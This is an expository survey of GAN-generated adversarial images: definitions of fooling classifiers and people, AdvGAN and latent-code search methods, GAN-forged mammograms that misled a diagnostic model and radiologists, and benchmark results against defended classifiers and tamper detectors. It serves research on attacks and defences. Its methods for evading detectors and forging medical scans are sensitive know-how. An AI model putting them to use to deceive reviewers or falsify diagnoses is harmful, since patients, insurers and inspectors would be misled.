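# GAN-Generated Adversarial Examples That Pass Both Automated Detectors and Human Inspection

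## Adversarial examples, GANs and three ways to fool a person

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs, such as one that any person would call a panda but image-recognition software labels a gibbon. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other, one producing data (most often images) and the other learning to distinguish those data from real ones. Since about 2018, researchers have used GANs to produce adversarial images that still look ordinary to people. Whether such an image gets past both an automated check and a human one depends on what kind of software does the checking and on what exactly the person gets wrong.

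### How a small change misleads a classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, scores every label and returns the one with the highest score. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and nothing in the training forces it to rely on the features that people use.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same perturbation could also mislead another network trained on different photographs.

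Most attacks limit the size of the perturbation, usually by capping the change to any single pixel. This cap is called the perturbation bound. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 8 bits, so each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. With a bound of 4/255, an attacker can set a grey pixel with the value 120 anywhere from 116 to 124, a difference that hardly anyone would spot on a screen. The attacker can change every other pixel by up to the same amount, raising some and lowering others. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 such values, so the attacker can combine a great many small changes.

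Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why small changes add up. Much of what a neural network does is multiply its inputs by weights and sum the results. Suppose each input can change by at most ε, the weights have average size m and there are n inputs. An attacker who changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε × m × n, which grows with the size of the image even though ε stays fixed. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and the 150,528 inputs above, a typical input contributes 0.00007, but the sum moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. The panda that became a gibbon comes from this paper, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

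A tight bound also lets researchers assume, without checking, that the correct label has stayed the same, because the change is so small. But the bound is a poor measure of what people see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but is a large perturbation by any of the usual measures. Two images at the same measured distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

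An unrestricted adversarial example is not limited to a small, bounded change to an existing image. It may be a recoloured photograph or an image generated from scratch by a GAN. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines it as any realistic-looking image x for which f(x) ≠ o(x), where f is the classifier and o is the label people would give. Without a bound, that label can't be assumed and people have to be asked, so Song and colleagues used five paid workers for each image.

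Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target classifier's internal parameters and can compute which direction to change each pixel to raise the error. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but may be able to submit images and observe the classifier's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and rely on the resulting images to fool the real target too. White-box tests help find the worst case, but most outsiders are closer to the black-box setting.

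### The contest inside a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a way to make new data that resemble a given collection, rather than as a tool for attacks. The word "adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) distinguish GAN training from "adversarial training", which in the attack literature means a defence in which developers add adversarial examples to a classifier's training data.

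The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers, z, and turns it into an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real collection. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one objective:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

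Here x is a real image and E means the average over many images. The term E[log D(x)] is high when the discriminator gives real images scores near 1, and E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] is high when it gives generated images scores near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. The generator cannot change the real images, so it can lower the total only by producing images that score higher.

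For example, if the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, the total is about −0.21. If the generated images become so good that the discriminator can do no better than give every image 0.5, the total falls to −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest total the generator can achieve against an optimal discriminator, and that it does so only when its images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

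In practice, training alternates between one or more small updates to the discriminator and one to the generator. Early on, the generated images are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the formula gives the generator almost no signal about how to improve. The usual remedy is to train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it does not cover every way that real networks can fail. The paper describes one such failure, in which the generator turns many different values of z into the same image.

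No human viewer takes part in GAN training. A high score from the discriminator means that one network, at one stage of its training, could not tell the image from real ones. Only experiments with people can show whether they can. To turn a GAN into an attack, researchers add the goal of making another model give a wrong answer. AdvGAN, an early design, has the generator produce a perturbation for an existing photograph, while Song and colleagues search through the images that a generator can make from scratch.

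### Two programs called "detector"

Claims that an image "evades automated detection" can refer to two different kinds of program. The target classifier is the model that the attacker wants to mislead, and it usually identifies what an image shows, such as the kind of animal, the type of road sign or the person pictured. A tamper detector checks whether someone has altered or synthesised the input. An altered photograph of a stop sign might be classified as a speed limit sign but still be flagged by a tamper detector. A tamper detector might also miss a GAN-made portrait that doesn't mislead any classifier about what it shows. The discriminator is a separate program that the attacker uses in training and the defender never runs.

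Tamper detectors are also machine-learning models, or contain them, so attackers can target them directly. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked detectors that pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. These detectors measure the distance between the image and its rebuilt copy, and treat a small distance as a sign of AI generation. Imperceptible changes to fake images increased that distance, so the detectors classified them as real. Software built to detect adversarial examples also has a weak record. NIST cites work that bypassed ten such methods, and a later result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

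### What the person gets wrong

"Fooling a person" is at least as ambiguous. Suppose someone slightly changes thousands of pixels in a photograph of a dented car door, and an insurer's software labels the door undamaged. An insurance clerk who looks at the photograph correctly sees a dented door but cannot tell the picture from an unedited one. This is an *unnoticed alteration*, because the clerk is wrong only about whether the photograph was edited.

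Suppose someone alters the texture in a photograph of a coiled garden hose, and a viewer who glances at it says "snake". The picture still shows a hose, so the viewer is wrong about the content. This is a *misperception*, a much stronger effect than the clerk's. Before Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) could look for it in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, they had to define an adversarial example. They insist that the defining feature is that it causes a mistake. If the definition required a departure from human judgement, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible. The same would follow if it required the change to be imperceptible, because a change that alters a person's answer has altered what that person perceives. To identify a mistake, they need a standard of correctness other than the viewer's own answer. They use the label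 that people gave the clean original, assuming that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class. They concede that it is hard to say what the "real" class is once an image no longer corresponds to a photograph of any actual scene.

In the last case, *accepted false content*, the viewer correctly reads an image that is itself false. For example, researchers have used GANs to insert tumours into chest scans. A radiologist who reports a tumour at that spot has read the scan accurately, but the patient has no tumour. Unlike the clerk's photograph, which still showed the car accurately, the scan misrepresents the patient. The radiologist's skill in reading scans offers no protection unless it includes spotting forgeries.

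### A definition in which people are never wrong

The most exact definition of an unrestricted adversarial example comes from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human viewers. They start from an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the target classifier f gets right, and from an altered version of it, x′. The altered version qualifies if it meets three conditions:

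- People keep the original label. The label that annotators most often choose for x′ is the one they most often choose for x.
- The model errs. Its answer, f(x′), differs from the label that annotators most often choose for x′.
- People rate x′ as about as real as unaltered images. The average ratings differ by no more than a tolerance, Δ.

Without the requirements on the original picture, an attacker could claim success by making no change to a picture the classifier already got wrong, or by pushing the classifier from one valid label to the other on a picture that has two.

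Fazlija and colleagues use a rating scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real") and set Δ at 0.2. If unaltered photographs average 0.9, altered ones have to average between 0.7 and 1.1. None of the six attacks they showed to viewers met this standard. Raters judge one image at a time, without the original beside it, so the test is easier to pass than a direct comparison. The standard also depends on the collection the originals come from. ImageNet, which Fazlija and colleagues use, contains older photographs with low resolution and odd lighting, and an altered image that shares those quirks can pass without looking like a good photograph.

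Fazlija and colleagues measure the model's error against the label that people give, so under their definition people cannot be wrong about the content. If most annotators call the hose a snake, the label has changed and the image no longer qualifies as an adversarial example. The scan with the added tumour doesn't qualify either, because radiologists would label the original scan healthy and the altered one diseased. Diagnostic software that reported the tumour would agree with the radiologists and so would not count as wrong, even though the scan had deceived both about the patient.

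Earlier definitions also take human judgement as the truth. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. An attack counted only if every human judge agreed on the label and the model confidently gave the other one. The formula from Song and colleagues relies on human judgement in the same way. This is reasonable for testing a classifier, because the test needs correct labels and people are the obvious source of them. But studies built on these definitions can show only that viewers miss an alteration, not that they misread an image or believe a false one. The definitions also differ in which images they include. Song and colleagues include images that a GAN makes from scratch, while Fazlija and colleagues exclude them because there is no original to compare them with.

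### When an attacker needs to fool the person as well

Gilmer and colleagues asked why an attacker would care whether anyone notices an attack. They criticised a large body of research on defences that claimed to be about security but studied a rather artificial game, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit. The tightest rule allows only changes that a person could not detect by comparing the result with the starting image. Under looser rules, the attacker may make any change that preserves the content, or submit any input that would look real to an observer, any input that carries a required message, or any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to obey the tightest rule, and did not find a compelling example.

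Their cases are mostly mundane. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade copyright-matching software, but viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate obvious cropping. If a driver makes a camera misread a number plate, the ticket may just go to the wrong person, who challenges it and brings in a human reviewer. A spray that spoils the photograph for both the software and the reviewer would work better.

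Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that subtlety can help, because a less visible attack is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. They also describe their scenarios as sketches, and their failure to find an example dates from 2018. Their argument against requiring invisibility is still strong. It has less force against the looser requirement that an image look real, as their own discussion of face recognition shows. At a checkpoint with both a camera and a guard, an attacker who has to pass for a particular person would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which deceives both, to a pair of patterned glasses that deceives only the camera. The disguise does not have to look identical to anything, as long as it does not make the guard suspicious, and the forged scan has to meet much the same standard.

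The checkpoint is a case of *joint evasion*, in which the same input passes both the automated system and the human reviewer. Claims about GAN-made adversarial examples often imply joint evasion, but separate tests of the software and the viewers cannot establish it. If 60% of a set of images mislead the target classifier (the attack success rate) and viewers accept 50% of the same set as genuine, the share that does both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The low end is plausible because the larger changes that mislead a classifier most reliably are probably also the ones people notice. To measure joint evasion, an experimenter has to show the same images to the software and the reviewers and count those that pass both. The reviewers also need the time and instructions they would have on the job, because a person asked only to name the object in a picture has no reason to look for signs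 of forgery.

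## How a generator is trained to mislead a classifier

GAN-based attacks differ mainly in what the generator controls. In some, it produces a small perturbation for an existing photograph. In others, it stays fixed while an attacker searches its possible outputs for one that a classifier gets wrong. In a third kind, it redraws the picture, for example so that a healthy scan shows signs of cancer. The weakest assumption in all of these designs is that a neural network, rather than a person, can keep the image looking real.

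### Adding a small perturbation

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which alters existing images. Its generator starts from a photograph, x, where an ordinary generator starts from random numbers. It outputs a perturbation, G(x), and adding the two gives the altered image, x + G(x). The altered image then goes to the discriminator, which scores how real it looks, and to the target classifier, f, which stays fixed throughout training. Three terms measure how well the generator is doing:

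- Misleading the classifier: L_adv = E[ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)]. Here t is the label that the attacker wants and ℓ_f is the measure of error that the classifier's developers used to train it. The term is low when the classifier gives the altered image the label t.
- Satisfying the discriminator: L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]. This is the usual GAN objective, with an altered photograph in place of a wholly generated image.
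- Keeping the perturbation small: L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]. The overall size of the perturbation, ‖G(x)‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The term is zero until the size passes a limit, c, and then grows with the excess.

The combined objective is

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

where α and β are weights that the researcher chooses. Training adjusts the generator to lower L and the discriminator to raise it.

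This example uses invented numbers to illustrate one training step. Suppose an image of a handwritten 3 has only four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants the classifier to read it as an 8. The generator at first lightens two pixels by 0.10 and darkens the other two by 0.10, giving the perturbation an overall size of 0.20. With c set at 0.15, the excess is 0.05. The training program then calculates which small adjustments to the generator's weights would lower the total, and makes them. After this step, the generator changes each pixel by only 0.08, but in a pattern that affects the classifier more. The last column of the table shows a much cruder perturbation, which changes every pixel by 0.20. The weight α is 1, and the table omits log D(x), which the generator can't affect.

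| | Before the update | After the update | A cruder perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability for "8" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Misleading term, −log of that probability | 2.30 | 1.39 | 0.51 |
| Discriminator's score, D | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Discriminator term, log(1 − D) | −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.05 |
| Size of the perturbation | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Excess over 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
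| Total with β = 10 | 2.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Total with β = 1 | 2.13 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

With β at 10, the update lowers the total from 2.58 to 0.98, and the cruder perturbation would give a much higher total. With β at 1, the cruder perturbation has the lowest total, even though the discriminator rates the image as almost certainly altered. The discriminator's score is one of several terms in the total, so a large enough gain against the classifier can outweigh it.

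The discriminator is updated next. If that lowers its score for the altered image from 0.40 to 0.25, the generator's total (with β = 10) rises back to 1.20, where the next round starts. A real training step averages over many images, 128 at a time in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. They also used slightly different formulas for the first two terms. Their misleading term stops falling once the attacker's label has the highest score, so raising that score further does not reduce the generator's total.

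The choice of weights also matters in real systems. Xie, Wu and He (2024) tried values from 0.0001 to 1 for each of the two weights in *NODE-AdvGAN*, a later variant of the design. Putting more weight on misleading the classifier raised the attack success rate. Without involving human viewers in the choice, they settled on 0.01 for both weights, which gave the best average of attack success and a computed measure of similarity to the original.

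Xiao and colleagues also tested how much each part of the objective contributes. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and let every version change any pixel by up to 0.3. One version combined the misleading term with a penalty on perturbations of any size, and the classifier gave 86.2% of its images the label the attacker wanted. Replacing that penalty with the hinge term, which tolerates perturbations smaller than c, raised the rate to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

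Only the final gain, of 7.2 percentage points, reflects the discriminator, and it is a gain in how often the images mislead the classifier. The experiment did not measure whether the discriminator made the digits look more natural. The gain is a little surprising, because the discriminator term is meant to keep images realistic. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's images succeed so often because they are closer to real ones, but this comparison doesn't test that. They also give a single figure for each version, with no indication of how much it varies between training runs. The bound was also loose, since a change of 0.3 turns a black background pixel a clearly visible dark grey.

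AdvGAN's practical advantage is speed. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the trained generator produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than a hundredth of a second, while an attack that optimises each image separately took more than three hours. After training, the generator also no longer needs the target classifier, so they call the attack "semi-whitebox".

Training the generator requires the classifier's internal parameters, because the training program must calculate how each change to the perturbation affects the classifier's error. When those parameters were hidden, Xiao and colleagues used a local copy of the classifier instead, but a copy trained only on ordinary images often worked poorly. Such a copy can match the hidden model's outputs on ordinary images but not on altered ones, so they kept updating the copy as the generator's output changed, which worked much better.

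### Searching a generator's possible images

An ordinary generator starts from a list of random numbers called a latent code. Similar codes usually produce similar images, so small changes to a code can thicken a pen stroke or narrow a building. An attacker can therefore train a GAN in the normal way and then, without changing it further, search for a code whose image the classifier mislabels. That image can differ from any starting image by far more than a perturbation bound would allow.

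Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched near the code of an existing image. A GAN has no built-in way to find that code, so they trained a separate network, the inverter, I, to work backwards from images to codes. Its training has two goals. An image that goes through the inverter and then the generator should come back almost unchanged, and so should a code that goes through the generator and then the inverter. The adversarial example is then

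x* = G(z*), where z* is the code nearest to I(x) such that f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x).

To find z*, Zhao and colleagues sampled thousands of random codes close to I(x) and widened the range until at least one of the resulting images changed the classifier's answer. Of the images that did, they kept the one whose code was nearest to I(x). A second procedure, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, was about four times as fast. Both procedures need only the classifier's answers, so they work even on a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. A random forest has no gradient for an attack like AdvGAN to follow.

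The changes are easier to interpret than a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, read it as a 3. Zhao and colleagues also used a classifier that distinguished churches from towers with only 71.3% accuracy. The search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower to change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower".

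If that last change puts a tower in the picture, a classifier that answers "tower" has arguably made no mistake. The formula allows this because it requires the answer to change but not to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes to the code leave the class the same, and that images further from the original can look as if they belong to another class. They note that pixel attacks have the same problem when the perturbation is large. The problem should get worse as classifiers improve, because the search has to go further to change a better classifier's answer. In their tests on digits, the average distance between the original and adversarial codes was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, with 98.7%.

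Song and colleagues do not need an original image. They used a kind of GAN whose generator, g, takes a class label along with the code, so that they can ask it for a 3 or a 7. This GAN also includes an auxiliary classifier, c, which learns to recognise the classes during training. The attacker chooses a source label, which people should see in the image, and a target label, which the classifier should give it. Starting from a random code, z⁰, the search adjusts z to lower

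L = L₀ + λ₁ L₁ + λ₂ L₂

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ play the same role as α and β in AdvGAN. The terms are:

- L₀ = −log f(target | g(z, source)), which is low when the target classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants.
- L₁, the average over the entries of the code of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which is zero while every entry stays within ε of its starting value.
- L₂ = −log c(source | g(z, source)), which is low when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the source label.

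Suppose the attacker wants an image of a 3 that the target classifier classifies as an 8. If the target classifier gives "8" a probability of 0.8, L₀ is 0.22. If the auxiliary classifier gives "3" a probability of 0.9, L₂ is 0.11. Both losses are low, so the search has found a good candidate.

L₁ resembles a perturbation bound, but it limits the code and is meant to keep the generated images varied. Without it, every search might end at the same image. Song and colleagues also tried adding a small pixel perturbation to the generated image, which combines the two kinds of attack. They explain why suitable codes exist by applying Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument about pixels to the entries of the code. Their explanation assumes an idealised generator that always produces a proper image of the requested class.

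Real generators don't always produce an image of the intended class, and L₂ is meant to compensate. It works only if the auxiliary classifier and the target classifier tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesize. *AT-GAN* (2019), a later paper on generating unrestricted adversarial examples, objects that an image can satisfy the auxiliary classifier without looking realistic to a person. The objection is fair, since classifiers can confidently label patterns that people wouldn't recognize as anything. Song and colleagues also had people check the images, and these checkers failed to see a 1 in about half of the images meant to show one.

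Neither search uses the discriminator, which influenced the generator only during the GAN's training. A code that misleads the classifier may well be an unusual one, for which the generator had little training and produces a poor image. Neither method has a term that checks for this directly.

### Redrawing the content

Image-to-image translation turns a picture of one kind into the corresponding picture of another kind, such as a summer landscape into a winter one. With in-painting, the attacker blanks out part of an image and a generator fills the gap, using the surroundings as a guide and leaving the rest unchanged. Either method can put false content into an otherwise genuine image.

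Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used image-to-image translation on mammograms from 1,284 women. They first trained a diagnostic model to tell scans with cancer from scans without it. They then trained one generator to remove the signs of cancer from a scan and another to add them. Each takes a whole mammogram and returns a redrawn one. For the generator that removes cancer, the loss is

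−Dis(y′) + ‖y′ − y‖² / ‖y‖²

where y is the original scan, y′ is the redrawn one and Dis is the discriminator's score on a logarithmic scale. The second part measures how much of the scan has changed, relative to its overall brightness. For the generator that adds cancer, the two kinds of scan swap places.

The generator learns to change the diagnosis because the discriminator is trained to tell redrawn cancer scans from real scans of healthy women. A redrawn scan that still showed a tumour would be easy to tell apart from the healthy ones, however realistic it looked, so it has to look both real and healthy to get a high score from the discriminator. The training objective has no term for misleading the diagnostic model.

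The discriminator also began as a copy of the trained diagnostic model, with a new final layer to score real against fake. Zhou and colleagues did this to speed up training, but it meant that the discriminator started with the features the diagnostic model uses to recognise cancer. Changes that got past the discriminator were therefore probably more likely to mislead the diagnostic model. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version with an unrelated discriminator, so it's unclear how much this helped. The altered scans misled the diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. An outsider without access to that model might do worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a similar generator on other mammograms, but they did not try it.

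The term that measures change keeps most of the breast as it was, which matters because a lesion takes up so little of the image. But it only weakly limits local changes. In a scan of uniform brightness, changing 1% of the area by half the brightness gives a value of 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, and changing the whole scan by 5% gives 0.05² = 0.0025. A conspicuous new lump and a faint overall haze can therefore get the same penalty from this term, and only the discriminator can penalize one more than the other.

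Zhou and colleagues first trained the generator to reproduce its input, until the relative change was below 0.002. They then trained the discriminator's new final layer on its own, and after that trained the two networks against each other. They stopped when the discriminator rated real healthy scans and redrawn ones almost equally convincing, with scores that differed by less than 0.01.

### The discriminator as a substitute for a viewer

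Of the five radiologists who later looked at these mammograms, the best recognised 71% of the fakes and the worst recognised 29%. Nearly equal discriminator scores for real and fake images evidently did not guarantee that an expert would be fooled. The discriminator learns only from its training images, and it learns no anatomy beyond what helps separate real images from fakes.

Discriminators are themselves vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) found that several GANs commonly generated pairs of almost identical images, one of which the discriminator scored as fake and the other as real. The generator was not instructed to attack the discriminator in this way, but ordinary training rewards anything that raises the score. Li and colleagues also attacked trained discriminators directly, by changing an image in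 small steps. An attack succeeded after three or four steps on average, and the researchers could not tell the altered image from the original by eye.

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, penalised discriminators whose scores changed under small perturbations, and found that the generators then produced better images. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a separate neural network to compare the statistics of real and generated images, with lower values being better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the distance fell from 34.25 to 24.06 for a GAN with the original objective, and on a collection of celebrity faces it fell from 34.63 to 12.04. Without the penalty, the discriminators had clearly given the generators a poor training signal. Zhou and Krähenbühl attribute the gain to a smoother, more stable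 signal, so it doesn't show that the penalised discriminators judged realism as a person would.

Discriminators may also respond differently from people to fine detail. An image's high-frequency content is whatever changes sharply from one pixel to the next, such as film grain, hair or the edges of print. According to *SSD-GAN* (2020), discriminators lose this information because they repeatedly shrink an image as they process it. A generator could then leave odd fine detail in its images without affecting the score.

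Other experiments suggest the opposite. *F-Drop&Match* (2021) reports that altering a single frequency in an image can shift the discriminator's output considerably. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) gives examples in which a trained discriminator made the same prediction for a whole image and for its high-frequency content alone, although a person who saw only that content would miss most of the picture. Researchers also disagree about whether the discriminator causes the unnatural fine detail in GAN images. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) notes that most earlier work attributed this detail to the generator, particularly to the way it enlarges a small grid of numbers into a full image.

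These findings are not fully consistent, and they may depend on which GAN the researchers tested. Still, a discriminator that ignores fine detail or relies on it too heavily would be a poor substitute for a human viewer. The disagreement also matters for software checks. *F-Drop&Match* cites earlier work that used high-frequency content to tell generated images from real ones with almost 100% accuracy. Those generators had all been trained against a discriminator, yet their images still carried a trace that a simple tamper detector could find. That work did not test its detectors on images made to evade them.

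It is unclear whether AdvGAN's images look unaltered because of the discriminator or because of the perturbation bound. Xiao and colleagues found that viewers could not reliably tell the images from the originals, but the perturbations in that test were limited to 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. Almost any perturbation that small would be hard to see. The test did not include images from a version without the discriminator, so it can't separate the two explanations.

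Xie and colleagues provide a more useful comparison, although they computed visual similarity rather than asking viewers to judge it. Citing an earlier paper, they write that AdvGAN often introduces "excessive perturbations" and sacrifices visual similarity for a higher success rate. They then compared it on CIFAR-10 with the iterative fast gradient sign method, which has no discriminator and changes an image in repeated small steps that each raise the classifier's error. Both methods could change any pixel value by up to 15 out of 255. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and gives 1 for identical images. Against the classifier VGG16, AdvGAN succeeded more often (97.1% versus 90.5%), but its images were less similar to the originals (0.824 versus 0.942). Against ResNet34, AdvGAN did worse on both measures, with a success rate of 86.9%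 versus 91.8% and a similarity of 0.836 versus 0.940.

Their figures for overall error also show roughly how much of the bound each attack used. Against VGG16, the typical change to a pixel value works out to about 13 for AdvGAN and 7 for the iterative method, out of the 15 allowed. AdvGAN used most of the allowed range even though its generator had trained against a discriminator and a size penalty. In this test, the perturbation stayed small in large part because of the bound.

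The generator may be part of the problem. Xie and colleagues' design, NODE-AdvGAN, keeps AdvGAN's discriminator but builds up the perturbation over several small steps instead of producing it all at once. That raised the similarity against VGG16 to 0.861, with a success rate of 97.5%, but the similarity was still well below the iterative method's 0.942. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, however, the iterative method succeeded only 14.5% of the time against a third classifier, DenseNet121, compared with 85.5% for AdvGAN. SSIM also doesn't directly measure how natural an image looks to people, so a less similar image could in principle look just as natural.

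Without a tight bound, the generator has to produce a convincing image unaided. When Song and colleagues paired their generated digits with real ones, workers picked out the generated digit more than three-quarters of the time, compared with half by guessing. Their digits and Xiao and colleagues' photographs are too different for a direct comparison, but this pattern would be expected if the bound was the main reason the photographs looked convincing. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train the same attack with and without a discriminator, under the same bound, and show people both sets of images.

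### The move to diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and repeats the process until a picture emerges. An attacker can steer those steps towards a picture that a classifier gets wrong. A standard diffusion model has no discriminator, so it avoids the weaknesses specific to discriminators. But its training doesn't involve a human viewer either, and steering it towards a classifier's mistakes can still make it produce images that look wrong.

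Attacks based on diffusion models had appeared by 2023. In December 2024, Xie and colleagues cited two of them but built their own attack around a GAN, and listed a diffusion model as a generator to try in future. In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks on viewers, three that used diffusion models and three that changed an image's colours.

One study's selection suggests that by 2025 diffusion models had become a standard choice for unrestricted examples and GANs were no longer an obvious one. A single study is weak evidence for the whole field, and it does not show how many researchers were still using GANs in 2025 and 2026. For small perturbations, GANs are still clearly faster, because a trained generator alters an image in a single pass while a diffusion model usually needs many. In Xie and colleagues' tests, AdvGAN altered 10,000 small images in 0.12 seconds.

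## Benchmark tests against classifiers and tamper detectors

AdvGAN misleads almost any classifier that has no defence, but it usually fails against classifiers trained to resist such attacks. Tamper detectors can catch nearly all the forgeries from a generator they were trained on but miss nearly all of those from another.

### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues first attacked classifiers with no defence. The attack succeeded 99.3% of the time against Wide ResNet, a classifier for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Against Inception-v3, which handles much larger photographs, all 100 altered images received the wrong label the attacker wanted. When the classifier's parameters were hidden, the success rate against ResNet, another CIFAR-10 classifier, was 10.3% with a fixed local copy of the classifier and 78.5% with a continually updated one.

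They then tested AdvGAN's images on classifiers trained with three versions of adversarial training. The simplest adds examples from a single-step attack to the training data. Ensemble training also adds examples that mislead other networks, and iterative training uses a stronger attack that takes many small steps. The table gives AdvGAN's success rate against each defended classifier.

| Classifier | Single-step training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
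|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Digits, model B | 7.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Digits, model C | 18.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 16.0% | 14.3% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.3% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

AdvGAN did better than both older attacks in 14 of these 15 cases, but it still failed at least 70% of the time. The high figures for iterative training on CIFAR-10 are odd, because that is usually the strongest of the three defences. The two older attacks also had their best results there, at 14% to 23%. This may be because adversarially trained classifiers tend to misclassify more unaltered photographs, which would raise any attack's score unless the researchers excluded those mistakes.

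The attacker in this test did not know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator against the undefended version of each classifier and then tested its images on the defended version. They describe this as a weaker threat than an attacker who knows about the defence, and such an attacker would probably succeed more often.

The organisers of a public challenge released a digit classifier that had undergone iterative adversarial training and invited researchers to attack it. Xiao and colleagues write that AdvGAN took first place in the black-box setting "with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the classifier's accuracy under attack, not the attack's success rate, so AdvGAN misled the classifier on only about 7% of digits. With access to the classifier's parameters, AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93%, misleading it on about 11% of digits. The best of the other white-box attacks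 that Xiao and colleagues list reduced it to 91.69%.

### Newer tests on undefended classifiers

Xie and colleagues tested whether images made to mislead one CIFAR-10 classifier would also mislead others. Images from AdvGAN trained against the classifier VGG16 misled VGG19, which has a similar design, 92.6% of the time, but misled DenseNet121, which has a different design, only 34.7% of the time.

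Xie and colleagues' design, NODE-AdvGAN, did slightly better against DenseNet121, at 40.6%. They raised this to 65.9% by letting the generator change a pixel value by at most 10 out of 255 during training, then allowing 15 in the test. They suggest that a tight perturbation bound in training leads the generator to exploit weaknesses that many classifiers share rather than those specific to one.

They chose the value 10 partly using results from three classifiers that also appear in the final comparison, which probably inflates the CIFAR-10 figures. But the same setting also raised the success rate against unfamiliar classifiers by an average of 18 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

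Even with full access to the target model, ResNet34, NODE-AdvGAN had a success rate of 89.4%, compared with 97.5% for the best gradient-based attack.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four test input generators, including AdvGAN. Developers use these programs to find inputs on which their own model fails. Each generator started from 1,000 images per collection that the classifier had labeled correctly. AdvGAN succeeded less often with larger images and newer classifiers. Its success rate was 99.1% on handwritten digits, 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and 32.0% on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories.

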